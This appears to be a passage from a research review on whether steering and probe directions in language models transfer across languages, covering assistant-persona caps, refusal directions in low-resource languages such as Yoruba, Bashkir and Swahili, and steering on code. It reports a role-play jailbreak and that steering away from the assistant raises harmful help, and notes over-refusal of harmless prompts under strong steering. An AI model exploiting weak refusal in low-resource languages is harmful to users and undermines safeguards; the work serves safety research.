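Alignment with English was higher for languages with more text on the web. The average cosine was 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Vocabulary similarity to English did not explain these differences once Yoo and colleagues accounted for the amount of text. The number of tokens the model splits a language's text into explained part of these differences. The same trend appeared in Gemma 2 27B, and a weaker one appeared in Llama 3.3 70B.

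The model also stayed fully in character less often in low-resource languages, in 38% of its answers compared with 82% in high-resource languages. Including all the answers left the trend almost unchanged, so the filter did not create it. Translation quality is a more serious concern, because no native speakers checked the translations, and errors in Swahili or Burmese could change a vector's direction without making it vary between runs.

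Chinese did not fit the pattern. It is a high-resource language, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, yet its direction had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one. Its cosine with the other non-English directions averaged 0.509, compared with an average of 0.785 among those directions. The Chinese direction was also the longest of the 31, so the default assistant and the other roles were furthest apart in Chinese. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an extra rule-following component, perhaps related to the way Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese, but they did not test this explanation.

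#### A cap calibrated on English

Lu and colleagues also proposed a gentler intervention than constant steering. It acts only when the model drifts too far from the assistant. If v is the assistant direction scaled to length 1 and τ is the cap, it changes an activation x to

x′ = x + max(0, τ − v · x) v

Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for an activation's score along the direction. With τ = 10, it raises a score of 7 to 10 and leaves a score of 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores in their English calibration data.

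Yoo and colleagues measured where the model's ordinary answers fall relative to this value, averaged over the eight layers where the cap applies. The default state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and generally furthest below in low-resource languages. A cap meant to act on unusual drift in English would therefore tend to alter ordinary answers in the other 30 languages. The same kind of offset breaks a probe's threshold, but that only triggers alerts and doesn't change what users receive.

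The study does not show how much harm this would do, because it measured the positions of the default states but did not run the cap. Moving a harmless answer further towards the assistant might make little difference or might damage the text. The obvious fix is to set τ separately for each language from the model's own answers, which requires no labeled examples of harm.

The low default scores might also help explain why role-play jailbreaks work better in low-resource languages, where the model may need a smaller shift to leave the assistant role. The average distance from the default state to a fully harmful answer was 5.7% of the activation's length in low-resource languages and 8.0% in high-resource ones. But these averages cover only three low-resource and two high-resource languages, and their confidence intervals overlap.

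#### Steering towards and away from the assistant

To test whether the different directions affected behaviour, Yoo and colleagues used a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral, Machiavellian chatbot. They combined it with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, with the jailbreak and the requests in the same language. They used a second model to measure how often the answers gave clear and useful help.

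Without steering, the model gave harmful help 51.1% of the time. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. The native direction was only slightly more effective than the English one, producing 2.1 percentage points more harmful help when steering away from the assistant. When steering towards the assistant, it reduced harmful help more than the English direction at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant only at the weakest strength, where it was 1.8 points.

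An operator with only the English direction would therefore have got most of the benefit, even though the directions differ a good deal across languages. The English cap is more worrying than the direction, because it depends on absolute position along the direction.

Yoo and colleagues also cite two studies of related vectors. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Evil Vectors Is Directionally Asymmetric*, Kim and Kang (2026) report that vectors for an "evil" persona transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than in the reverse direction. In the figurative-language results on Qwen3-8B, however, Bengali was an excellent source and a poor target, which suggests that this asymmetry does not hold for every behaviour. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) found that vectors built from English syllogisms also work in other languages.

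### Whether cosine predicts the effect

A simple argument says that it should. Suppose the native vector v and an imported vector u both have length 1 and a cosine of c. The imported vector is then

u = c v + √(1 − c²) w

where w is a direction at right angles to v. For a small push, the change in behaviour is roughly the dot product of the push with g, the direction in which the behaviour changes fastest. The effect of the imported vector is therefore

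g · u = c (g · v) + √(1 − c²) (g · w)

If w has no effect, the imported vector has a fraction c of the native vector's effect. With the average cosine of 0.743 from the persona study, that would be about 74%.

But w may also affect the behaviour, and its coefficient at that cosine is 0.67, almost as large as c. If w is half as effective as v, the imported vector has 108% of the native vector's effect. If w works against the behaviour with half the strength of v, the figure falls to 41%. A native vector is estimated from a limited set of examples and may not point along g, so an imported vector can outperform it, as the figurative-language results in English, German and Spanish show.

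The persona study fits the simple rule when steering away from the assistant, but not when steering towards it. The nine languages probably have an average cosine of about 0.7 with English, judging by the averages for each resource level. Steering away from the assistant raised harmful help by about 7 points, and the native direction's advantage of 2 points is close to what the rule predicts. Steering towards the assistant lowered harmful help by 28 points, so the rule predicts an advantage of around 8 points, but the actual advantage was much smaller. This may be because answers that strong steering has already made safe cannot become much safer.

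Tool choice shows this effect more clearly. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared the averages for a tool in English with those for the same tool in other languages, and also with those for different tools. If all the averages have similar lengths, these figures give a rough estimate for the steering vectors. Write s for the cosine between languages for the same tool, x for the cosine between languages for different tools, and k for the cosine between different tools within one language. The English and foreign steering vectors then have a cosine of

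(2s − 2x) / (2 − 2k) = (s − x) / (1 − k)

Different tools are probably at least as similar within a language as between languages. Setting k equal to x therefore gives a minimum.

| Model | Same tool, s | Different tools, x | Minimum cosine of the steering vectors | Calls switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.73 | 90–100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.855 | 0.666 | 0.57 | 90–100% |

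The success rates are nearly the same even though the minimum cosines differ. In English, the researchers found that the call flips at a single point as the strength increases. If a call flips at a strength of 0.4 and the operator applies 0.7, an imported vector with only 60% of the native vector's effect still reaches an effective strength of 0.42, which is enough to flip the call. A better test of the simple rule would compare the strength each vector needs for the same effect. Under that rule, an imported vector with a cosine of 0.6 should need about 1.7 times the strength of the native one.

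Sentiment steering seems to be the opposite case, with high cosines and weak effects. The English and Javanese sentiment vectors had average cosines of 0.98 on Gemma, 0.91 on Qwen3 and 0.97 on Llama, but success rates in Javanese were 38%, 10% and 5%. This is partly because the models write Javanese badly. The cosines also compare the whole vectors, while Laurent and colleagues added only selected entries. On Gemma, those entries had about a twentieth of the whole vector's length (about 0.25% of its squared length), so they could point in completely different directions in the two languages and hardly change the overall cosine.

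The most direct experiment on this question used vectors for languages rather than for tone, tools or persona. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B worked mathematics problems in English, followed by a question in one of 12 other languages. They used a vector for the question's language to shift the activations of the English examples towards that language. Then they replaced it with the vector for the most similar language, the vector for the least similar language or a random vector, all of the same length.

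| Vector | Average accuracy | Gain | Share of the native gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | – | – |
| Native | 65.9% | 4.9 points | 100% |
| Most similar language | 63.6% | 2.6 points | 53% |
| Random | 62.4% | 1.4 points | 29% |
| Least similar language | 62.1% | 1.1 points | 22% |

On average, vectors from more similar languages helped more, as the rule predicts. But a random vector, whose cosine with the native one should be close to zero, produced more than a quarter of the native vector's gain. One likely reason is that Kirtane and Huang chose the best layer, strength and position for each vector on separate validation questions, which gives even a useless vector several chances to help. After subtracting the random vector's gain from every vector's gain, the vector from the most similar language has about a third of the native vector's remaining gain, and the one from the least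 similar language has none.

On general text, the Catalan and Galician vectors have a cosine of 0.973, so swapping them should change almost nothing. Galician kept most of its gain with the Catalan vector, but Catalan lost its whole gain of 4.8 points with the Galician one. Judging by the scores, each language had only 84 test questions, so 4.8 points is a difference of four questions. Results for single languages are too noisy to test whether vectors with a high cosine are interchangeable, and even the average differences between the imported and random vectors could be due to chance.

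Cosine similarity is still useful as a warning sign. A value near zero gives no reason to expect transfer, and an outlier such as Chinese in Qwen3-32B is worth testing separately. Even when the value is high, researchers still need to measure behaviour in the target language.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

A probe's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how well steering will work. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues showed this across 32 languages in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for changing the language in which a model answers. The model receives 70 questions in each language, and the steering vector should make it answer all of them in one target language. The score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, one for answers in the target language and one for relevance to the question, so it is low if either is low.

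On Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes identified a text's language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Gurgurov and colleagues then steered the model at layer 20 with the probes' weights and with differences in mean activations, scaling both to the same length.

| Target | Probe direction | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| Chinese | 92.3 | 97.6 |
| Indonesian | 59.0 | 94.7 |
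| Arabic | 14.5 | 88.8 |
| Greek | 9.0 | 88.4 |
| Average of 32 languages | 48.6 | 84.5 |

Steering with the Greek probe direction had almost no effect. Only 4.8% of the answers were in Greek, and 3.1% of the questions were already in Greek. The answers remained relevant, so the vector had not damaged the model. At the same layer and strength, the difference in means produced Greek 96% of the time, so the model could be steered towards Greek. The probe had found a direction that identifies Greek text without causing the model to write it.

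Testing the probe directions only in English, Chinese and French would have given scores of about 90 or more and missed the failure in Greek. Results also depended on the model. On Aya Expanse 8B, the probe directions averaged 15.0 and scored only 12.2 even in English, while differences in means averaged 83.1. This comparison is less exact because the two methods used different strengths on that model.

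On Llama, difference-in-means vectors scored 49.8 for Swahili, 15.6 for Maltese and 8.5 for Tibetan, while a plain English instruction to answer in the target language scored 83.8, 68.7 and 33.5. For Swahili and Maltese, at least, the model could write the language, but the vector failed to make it do so.

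## Refusal directions across languages

The refusal direction transfers well between languages in which a model already refuses harmful requests, but only partly to languages in which it rarely refuses. Researchers disagree about whether this is because the model hardly represents the harm in a request written in a language such as Yoruba or Bashkir, or because it represents the harm and answers anyway. No probe could detect harmful requests in those languages if the first explanation is right, but an English probe might if the second is.

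### The case for a universal direction

The claim of universality comes from Wang and colleagues. They built a dataset called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They gave several models 572 harmful prompts in each language, translated the answers back into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to judge whether the model had complied.

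Adding the English refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions extracted from German and Thai had similar effects, so the transfer is not specific to English. The effect of removing the direction also transfers between languages. Measured by cosine similarity, the directions from different languages were nearly parallel at the layer and token position where the researchers extracted them.

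The claim covers only safety-aligned languages, those in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. The label is loose, since it includes Thai even though Qwen2.5 7B complied with 21% of harmful Thai prompts before any steering. Yoruba clearly does not qualify, and directions built from it transferred poorly on two of the three models tested.

### Separation and the silhouette score

Models refuse harmful requests more often in some languages than in others, although a shared refusal direction would suggest equal rates. Wang and colleagues argue that the direction is shared, but that harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated outside English, so many harmful ones fall short of the region where the model refuses.

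One experiment supports this directly. In plots of the activations, harmful requests that the models had answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. The researchers shifted the activations of the answered requests toward those of the refused ones, by the average difference between the two groups. Compliance on these requests fell from 100% to between 0% and 25% across three models and six languages, which included German, Korean and Thai but not Yoruba. The answered requests were therefore close to being refused, at least in these six languages.

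To measure the separation, they used the silhouette score. For a single request, let a be its average distance from the other requests in its own group, and b its average distance from the requests in the other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the silhouette score is the average of s over all requests. It is near 1 for tight groups far apart, near 0 for groups that overlap, and negative if requests tend to lie closer to the other group than to their own.

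The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with before steering, along with the silhouette score.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: silhouette | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance | Qwen2.5 7B: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 9.6% | 0.39 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 13.5% | 0.24 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
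| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 14.9% | 0.20 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 21.0% | 0.21 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 74.0% | 0.29 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the highest score on every model, and on Gemma the scores fall as compliance rises. On the other two models, Yoruba does not fit this pattern. By this measure, Llama separates harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that cluster tightly without being well separated from the harmless ones. That may be right, but then the score does not isolate separation, which their explanation depends on.

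A more basic problem with using the silhouette score as a guide to probes is that it depends on distances across all coordinates, while a probe uses only one direction. Suppose the first coordinate represents topic and the second represents harm, with harmful requests at (0, 1) and (10, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0) and (10, 0). Each request is 10 away from the other request in its group and about 5.5 away, on average, from the two requests in the other group, so the silhouette score is −0.45. A probe that reads only the second coordinate still has an AUROC of 1.0.

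Low silhouette scores are even more likely in high dimensions. For two spherical clouds in 100 dimensions, with means four standard deviations apart, the score is only about 0.04, but the best probe has an AUROC of 0.998. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model fails to represent harm.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very few resources, so it was unclear whether its behaviour was typical of such languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages: Belarusian, which is close to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic.

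| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance before | Compliance after adding the English direction | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% | 96% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% | 53% |

On the same model, the silhouette score was 0.356 for English and 0.085 for Yoruba. Separation therefore follows refusal more closely on this model than on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

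Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that the English direction has limited power in languages where the model rarely refuses. The second conclusion depends on how the effect is measured. The direction prevented about 49 harmful answers per 100 requests in Tajik, compared with 23 in Belarusian, where there were fewer to prevent. Compliance also fell by almost the same proportion in Tajik and Bashkir as in Yoruba on Gemma (52%), so the English direction roughly halved compliance in three unrelated languages with weak refusal. That effect is substantial, but the direction is a poor safeguard if it still lets through four in ten harmful requests.

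Directions built from Bashkir and Tajik worked much less well. Ivanova measured each direction's effect on refusal as a share of the largest change possible. This matters because the model was already answering about nine in ten harmful requests in both languages. Neither direction had the expected effect even in its own language, and the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English (1%). Calculated the same way from the published compliance rates, the Tajik direction's effect was 30% in English and 63% in Belarusian. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction works reliably in any language therefore fits Bashkir better than Tajik.

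Ivanova extracted the English refusal direction at layer 30, where its cosine similarity with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. Yet adding the English direction halved compliance in Bashkir. If the model used the extracted Bashkir direction, adding a nearly orthogonal vector should not have had this effect. More likely, the Bashkir direction was poorly estimated or came from the wrong layer. Ivanova found that similarity with English peaked at around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik, so comparing all languages at a single layer can hide a shared signal.

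The main limits are that Ivanova tested one model and relied on machine translation. Ivanova is not a native speaker of the three target languages, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a universal harm direction for the four African languages they studied. They translated questions from Do-Not-Answer, a set of English prompts that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each prompt, adapted to local phrasing and culture.

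Their main measure is the retained component, the share of the English direction that reappears in another language's direction. If r(en) is the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in English, and r(t) is the same difference in the target language, then

retained component = (r(en) · r(t)) / (r(en) · r(en))

The retained component is 100% if the two vectors are identical, 0% if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. For Swahili on Llama 3.1 8B, the dot product in the numerator is 4.73 and the one in the denominator is 17.32, so the retained component is 27%.

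The retained component equals the cosine between a language's vector and the English one, multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. On Llama, the Swahili vector has a cosine of 0.46 with the English vector and is 59% as long, which gives the same 27%. A language could therefore have a low retained component because its direction differs from the English one, or because its harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together.

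The table gives the retained component for the literal translations at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Every value except the one for Swahili on Llama is below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is consistent with Llama's behaviour, as native speakers who read the outputs found that the model refused harmful requests more appropriately in Swahili than in the other three languages.

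Oppong and colleagues also trained a harmfulness probe on English prompts, which it classified very accurately. It usually gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of harm. It gave higher probabilities for harmful Swahili prompts on both Llama and Mistral. The retained component would suggest this result for Llama, but not for Mistral, where it is −7.4%. The probe and the difference in means evidently rely on different information for Swahili on Mistral.

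These probabilities are averages over harmful prompts, so the kind of offset that makes a threshold set in one language fail in another could have lowered them. The AUROC in each language would show whether harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones.

Adapting the prompts to local culture made little difference. On Llama, the retained component for Swahili went from 27.3% to 27.7%, and no value in the table changed by more than about three points. The directions from literal and adapted prompts had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but do not connect them to their safety mechanisms. The models did give standard refusal phrases a probability of only about 1% in these languages. But the high cosines are poor evidence that the concepts are present, because both directions are computed by subtracting the same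 average of harmless prompts. A large difference in topic or style between the harmful and harmless prompts would appear in both directions, and that alone can bring the cosine close to 1.

### Representing harm and triggering refusal

A model has to represent a request as harmful before it can refuse it for that reason, and the two steps can fail separately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and say their own analysis concerns the later step, refusal.

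Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested the first step directly in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and used the same three models as in the silhouette table above. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

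The researchers then pooled ten high-resource languages to build one harmfulness direction and used it to score requests in the other languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the worst ones. It was often high in languages where the model seldom refused. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that the models cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages, which Aziz and colleagues explicitly dispute.

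Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the refusal direction, so fewer of them scored high enough for the model to refuse. Adding the direction restored much of the refusal, but low-resource languages needed a larger steering coefficient.

Made-up numbers show why the dose matters. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 5.

| Request | Score | After adding 2 | After adding 8 |
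|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| English, harmless | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Amharic, harmful | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Amharic, harmless | −2 | 0 | 6 |

Without steering, the model answers the harmful Amharic request, even though that request scores well above the harmless one. Adding 2 makes the model refuse the harmful request and changes nothing else. Adding 8 makes it refuse everything. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova report the effect of adding the direction only on harmful requests, so a fall in compliance to 0% could mean either that the model refuses just the harmful requests or that it refuses everything.

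Aziz and colleagues adjust the steering for each request instead of applying a constant amount. A small classifier, built from ten directions that the high-resource languages share, first classifies the request as harmful or harmless. The system then adds the harmfulness direction for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones. The table shows the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

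| Model | No steering | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 32 more examples per class from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The system achieved most of its improvement on Qwen and Gemma without any examples from the target language. On Llama, it did worse than no steering until it had such examples. With them, the three models together refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones.

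The remaining failures had different causes in different models. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered, the classifier had mislabeled 94% as harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, the classifier had labeled 68% correctly, and the model answered them even after the direction had been added. So "action failure" does not describe all the remaining cases.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar gap between harm and refusal in a multilingual model tested on Indic languages. Adding a harm direction at layer 10 made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had answered before, but only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length changed about 13% of the harmful cases. A refusal direction taken from the position where the answer begins separated refusals from answers cleanly, but adding it worked in at most one case in five.

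The layer also made a large difference. At the same strength, the harm direction restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. This is consistent with the model computing whether to refuse at around layers 11 and 12, after which a stronger harm signal comes too late. The samples were small, and the 65% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 78%, but the drop between layers is too large to be noise.

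### What stronger refusal costs

In *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, Faruna (2026) tried to increase refusal in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa using a direction built only from English prompts. The method sets a minimum for the score along that direction, much like the cap on the assistant-persona direction.

On Llama 3.1 70B, refusal of harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in all four languages. On smaller models, refusal of harmful requests rose less, or the models refused more harmless prompts. On Mistral 7B, refusal in Igala rose by 75 points, and the model refused 6% of harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5 7B, refusal in Hausa rose by 51 points, but the model also refused half of the harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, refusal rose by about 80 points, but the model also refused 98% to 100% of harmless prompts in these languages. This last result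 corresponds to the column for adding 8 in the example above.

Faruna did not measure how often the 70-billion-parameter model refused harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the effect there was selective. If it was, this would be the most impressive result in this literature. For Yoruba and Igala, steering also changed the model's output probabilities by more than the limit Faruna set for acceptable side effects.

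Many of the apparent refusals in the smaller models were expressions of confusion about the language. A single annotator checked 128 outputs and found this in most of those from 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% of the flagged refusals in Yoruba and 84% of those in Igala were genuine. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that, without steering, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals in that language depended little on whether a request was harmful.

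Faruna also reports that the English direction reduced refusal in Arabic, by 20 percentage points on the largest model and 10 on Qwen2.5 7B, and attributes this to a different internal geometry. That explanation is doubtful. In the same paper, Qwen2.5 7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests before steering, whereas Wang and colleagues found that it complied with only 16%. Such a large gap on the same model probably comes from differences in the prompts or in how each study identified refusals, which may also explain the decline under steering.

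### Why the studies disagree

The choice of languages explains part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues studied mostly languages in which models refuse well, while Ivanova, like Oppong and colleagues, chose languages in which they do not. But the sharpest disagreement is between Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues, who both studied Swahili and Amharic and both used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On Qwen, they also used neighbouring layers (16 and 15) and took the activation at the final input token, so language, model size, layer and token position cannot account for most of the difference there.

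The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. A retained component of 5% is compatible with a high AUROC if activations vary little along the English direction, but a negative component normally isn't, because it means that harmful prompts score lower on average than harmless ones. Oppong and colleagues found negative components for both Swahili and Amharic on Qwen, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher in every language. The prompts are the most likely cause of this difference.

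#### The harmless prompts

Aziz et al. and Wang et al. translated one set of harmless prompts into every language. Oppong et al. took their harmless prompts from unrelated datasets: a collection of safety-labeled prompts for English, a parallel text corpus for Twi, and versions of the Aya instruction dataset for the other three languages. Their difference in means therefore includes differences in style and subject between the harmful and harmless prompts, in addition to harm.

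This can hide a shared harm direction completely. Suppose the English difference is h + e and the target's is h + t, where h is an identical harm part and e and t are style parts twice as long as h. If all three are at right angles, the retained component is

|h|² / (|h|² + |e|²) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

even though the two languages represent harm in exactly the same way. If the style parts have a cosine of −0.3 with each other, the retained component becomes (1 − 1.2) / 5, or −4%. The results for Hausa and Amharic are thus compatible with a shared harm direction, though they do not demonstrate one.

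The harmful prompts differ too. PolyRefuse is mostly blunt instructions to do something plainly wrong. Do-Not-Answer also includes milder requests, such as one to prescribe antidepressants, which a model may decline for reasons other than harm.

#### Requests the model would have answered

Before averaging, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, judging by the probability of words that typically open a refusal. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, and they estimate that the models hardly ever refused in the four languages. Their target-language directions therefore come from comparing harmless requests with harmful ones that the model would mostly answer, whereas in English the model would often refuse the harmful ones.

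To see how much this could matter, suppose every harmful request adds a part h to the activation, and every refused one adds a further part r, at right angles to h and three times as long. If the model refuses all harmful requests in English and a share p of them in the target language, the English direction is h + r, the target direction is h + pr, and the retained component is

(1 + 9p) / (1 + 9)

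This is 91% for a language in which the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 11% for one in which it refuses 1%, even though the model represents harm identically in both. A retained component below 10% may therefore partly reflect how rarely the model refuses in that language.

Filtering also reduces the number of prompts available for computing a direction. PolyRefuse has 260 harmful training prompts per language, so if a model complies with 88% of them, only about 31 refused prompts remain to average, well short of the 128 that Wang and colleagues used. This may be why the Bashkir direction was so poor, since a direction averaged from a few dozen atypical prompts could fail even in its own language.

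#### Layer, position and size

Using one layer for every language disadvantages some of them, as the late peak for Bashkir shows. Token position also matters, because the model may represent harm and refusal at different tokens. Wang and colleagues looked for their direction at the tokens that close the user's turn, just before the model begins its answer, where a decision to refuse is likely to show. An English direction from these tokens may mainly represent refusal, so we may learn little from it about how the model represents harm in a language in which it never refuses.

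There is little evidence on how model size affects transfer for low-resource languages. Apart from Faruna's 70-billion-parameter model, all the low-resource results with a stated model size come from models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models usually understand low-resource languages better, so transfer could be better in the largest current models than in these results.

#### Translation and scoring

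Poor translation could weaken any of these results, but it does not explain the overall pattern. In PolyRefuse, prompts translated into Dutch and back into English scored 91 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 72 for Yoruba, so some of the weak transfer to Yoruba may come from garbled prompts. But Oppong and colleagues report the lowest figures, and their translations were probably the best because native speakers had corrected them.

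Scoring adds further noise. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B complied with 57% of harmful requests in Yoruba, which implies a refusal rate of 43%. Aziz and colleagues reported 67% for the same model on an extended version of the same dataset. Wang and colleagues scored back-translated answers with WildGuard, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which was more likely to label a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse, judged against human annotations. The 24-point gap between these rates is almost as large as the 30-point effect of adding the English direction in Yoruba.

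### An experiment that could settle it

The easiest test would be to repeat Oppong and colleagues' analysis with their English harmless prompts translated into the four languages and nothing else changed. If the retained component rose sharply, the difference in prompts would explain most of the conflict with Aziz and colleagues. If it stayed below 10%, the case against a shared direction would be much stronger.

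A fuller experiment would use parallel harmful and harmless prompts in perhaps six languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Bashkir, with German as a control in which refusal works. It would run several sizes of one model family and record activations at every layer, at the end of the request and just before the answer. Native speakers would check the prompts and sort the answers into compliance, refusal and failure to understand.

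The most important step is to analyse separately the harmful requests that the model answered. On those requests, the competing explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | AUROC of a native probe | AUROC of an English probe | Effect of adding the English harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the harm | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | No more refusals of harmful requests than of harmless ones |
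| It represents the harm in a different direction | High | About 0.5 | No more refusals of harmful requests than of harmless ones |
| It represents the harm in the shared direction, but too weakly to trigger refusal | High | High | Harmful requests refused first as the strength increases |
| It represents the harm, but refusal does not respond to it | High | High | Little change until the text breaks down |

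Adding the English refusal direction and a random direction of the same length, each at several strengths, would show whether any effect was specific to harm. Harmless prompts need to be tested at every strength too, because without them a model that refuses everything looks the same as a repaired one.

The evidence so far favours the third explanation for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen2.5 7B it points to a mixture of the third and fourth, since after steering the model still answered many requests that the classifier correctly identified as harmful. It is still unclear which explanation applies to Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova did not report how well the English direction ranks requests in either language, though the AUROC would take only a few minutes to compute from activations already collected.

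## Code, arithmetic and encoded text

Directions taken from English prose can steer a model while it writes sums or code, though most of the tests are narrow. There is much less evidence that a probe trained on prose works on code. With ciphers, transfer seems to depend largely on whether the model can decode the text.

### A sum and a Python function

Wu and colleagues, who proposed the semantic hub hypothesis, tested it on arithmetic by changing one number in a sum. Given "4=1+", Llama 2 and Llama 3 normally write "3". The researchers tried to get "2" instead, in three steps:

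1. They ran the model on English phrases that stop just before a number word and allow only one answer. "Eight equals to five plus" gives an activation for "three".
2. They took the difference between the activations for "two" and "three".
3. They scaled this difference and added it at the plus sign, at layer 25 of Llama 3 or layer 30 of Llama 2. Both models have 32 layers.

A run counted as a success only if the model wrote the smaller number and then made the sum correct, as in "4=1+2+1". At the best steering strength, the model did this in over 90% of 846 sums.

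The English vector clearly works on numerals. Wu and colleagues expected it to change the model's reasoning as well as its next token, but the repair is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Once the model has written "2", its context contains "4=1+2", and it may add "+1" simply to make the equation correct. Typing the "2" by hand, with no steering, would show how often this happens, but they report no such control.

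One test on code used 159 calls to Python's range function with a single argument, range(end). The function also accepts two arguments, range(start, end). The steering vector was Llama 2's output vector for "start" minus its output vector for "end". Adding it at the opening parenthesis, at layer 17, made the model write range(0, end) in up to 67% of cases. The vector probably did more than raise the score of the word "start", because the model wrote "0" instead.

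This is still a very small change, since range(end) and range(0, end) produce the same numbers. The steering altered the program's style but not what it does. "Start" and "end" are also common words in code, so the vector does not come purely from prose. Llama 3 was excluded from the test because it usually writes the two-argument form without steering. This suggests that the form is a natural second choice, which a random vector might sometimes produce too.

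In both experiments the vector had to change one token, and the researchers knew the right replacement in advance. Harmfulness and dishonesty usually depend on a whole request or program.

### How close code is to English

Much of the evidence for a shared space across languages comes from comparing sentences with their translations. The nearest equivalent for code would be to compare functions with their English descriptions. Wu and colleagues left out this comparison because they found that the two often correspond too loosely to produce similar activations.

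*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) ranked eleven programming languages by how close a model's representations of their code are to those of English problem descriptions halfway through the model. In all three models, scripting-like languages were closest and systems languages farthest, and shared words alone did not explain the order. Because the study paired programs with descriptions at random, it shows that some languages are closer to English than others, but not that a program is close to its own description.

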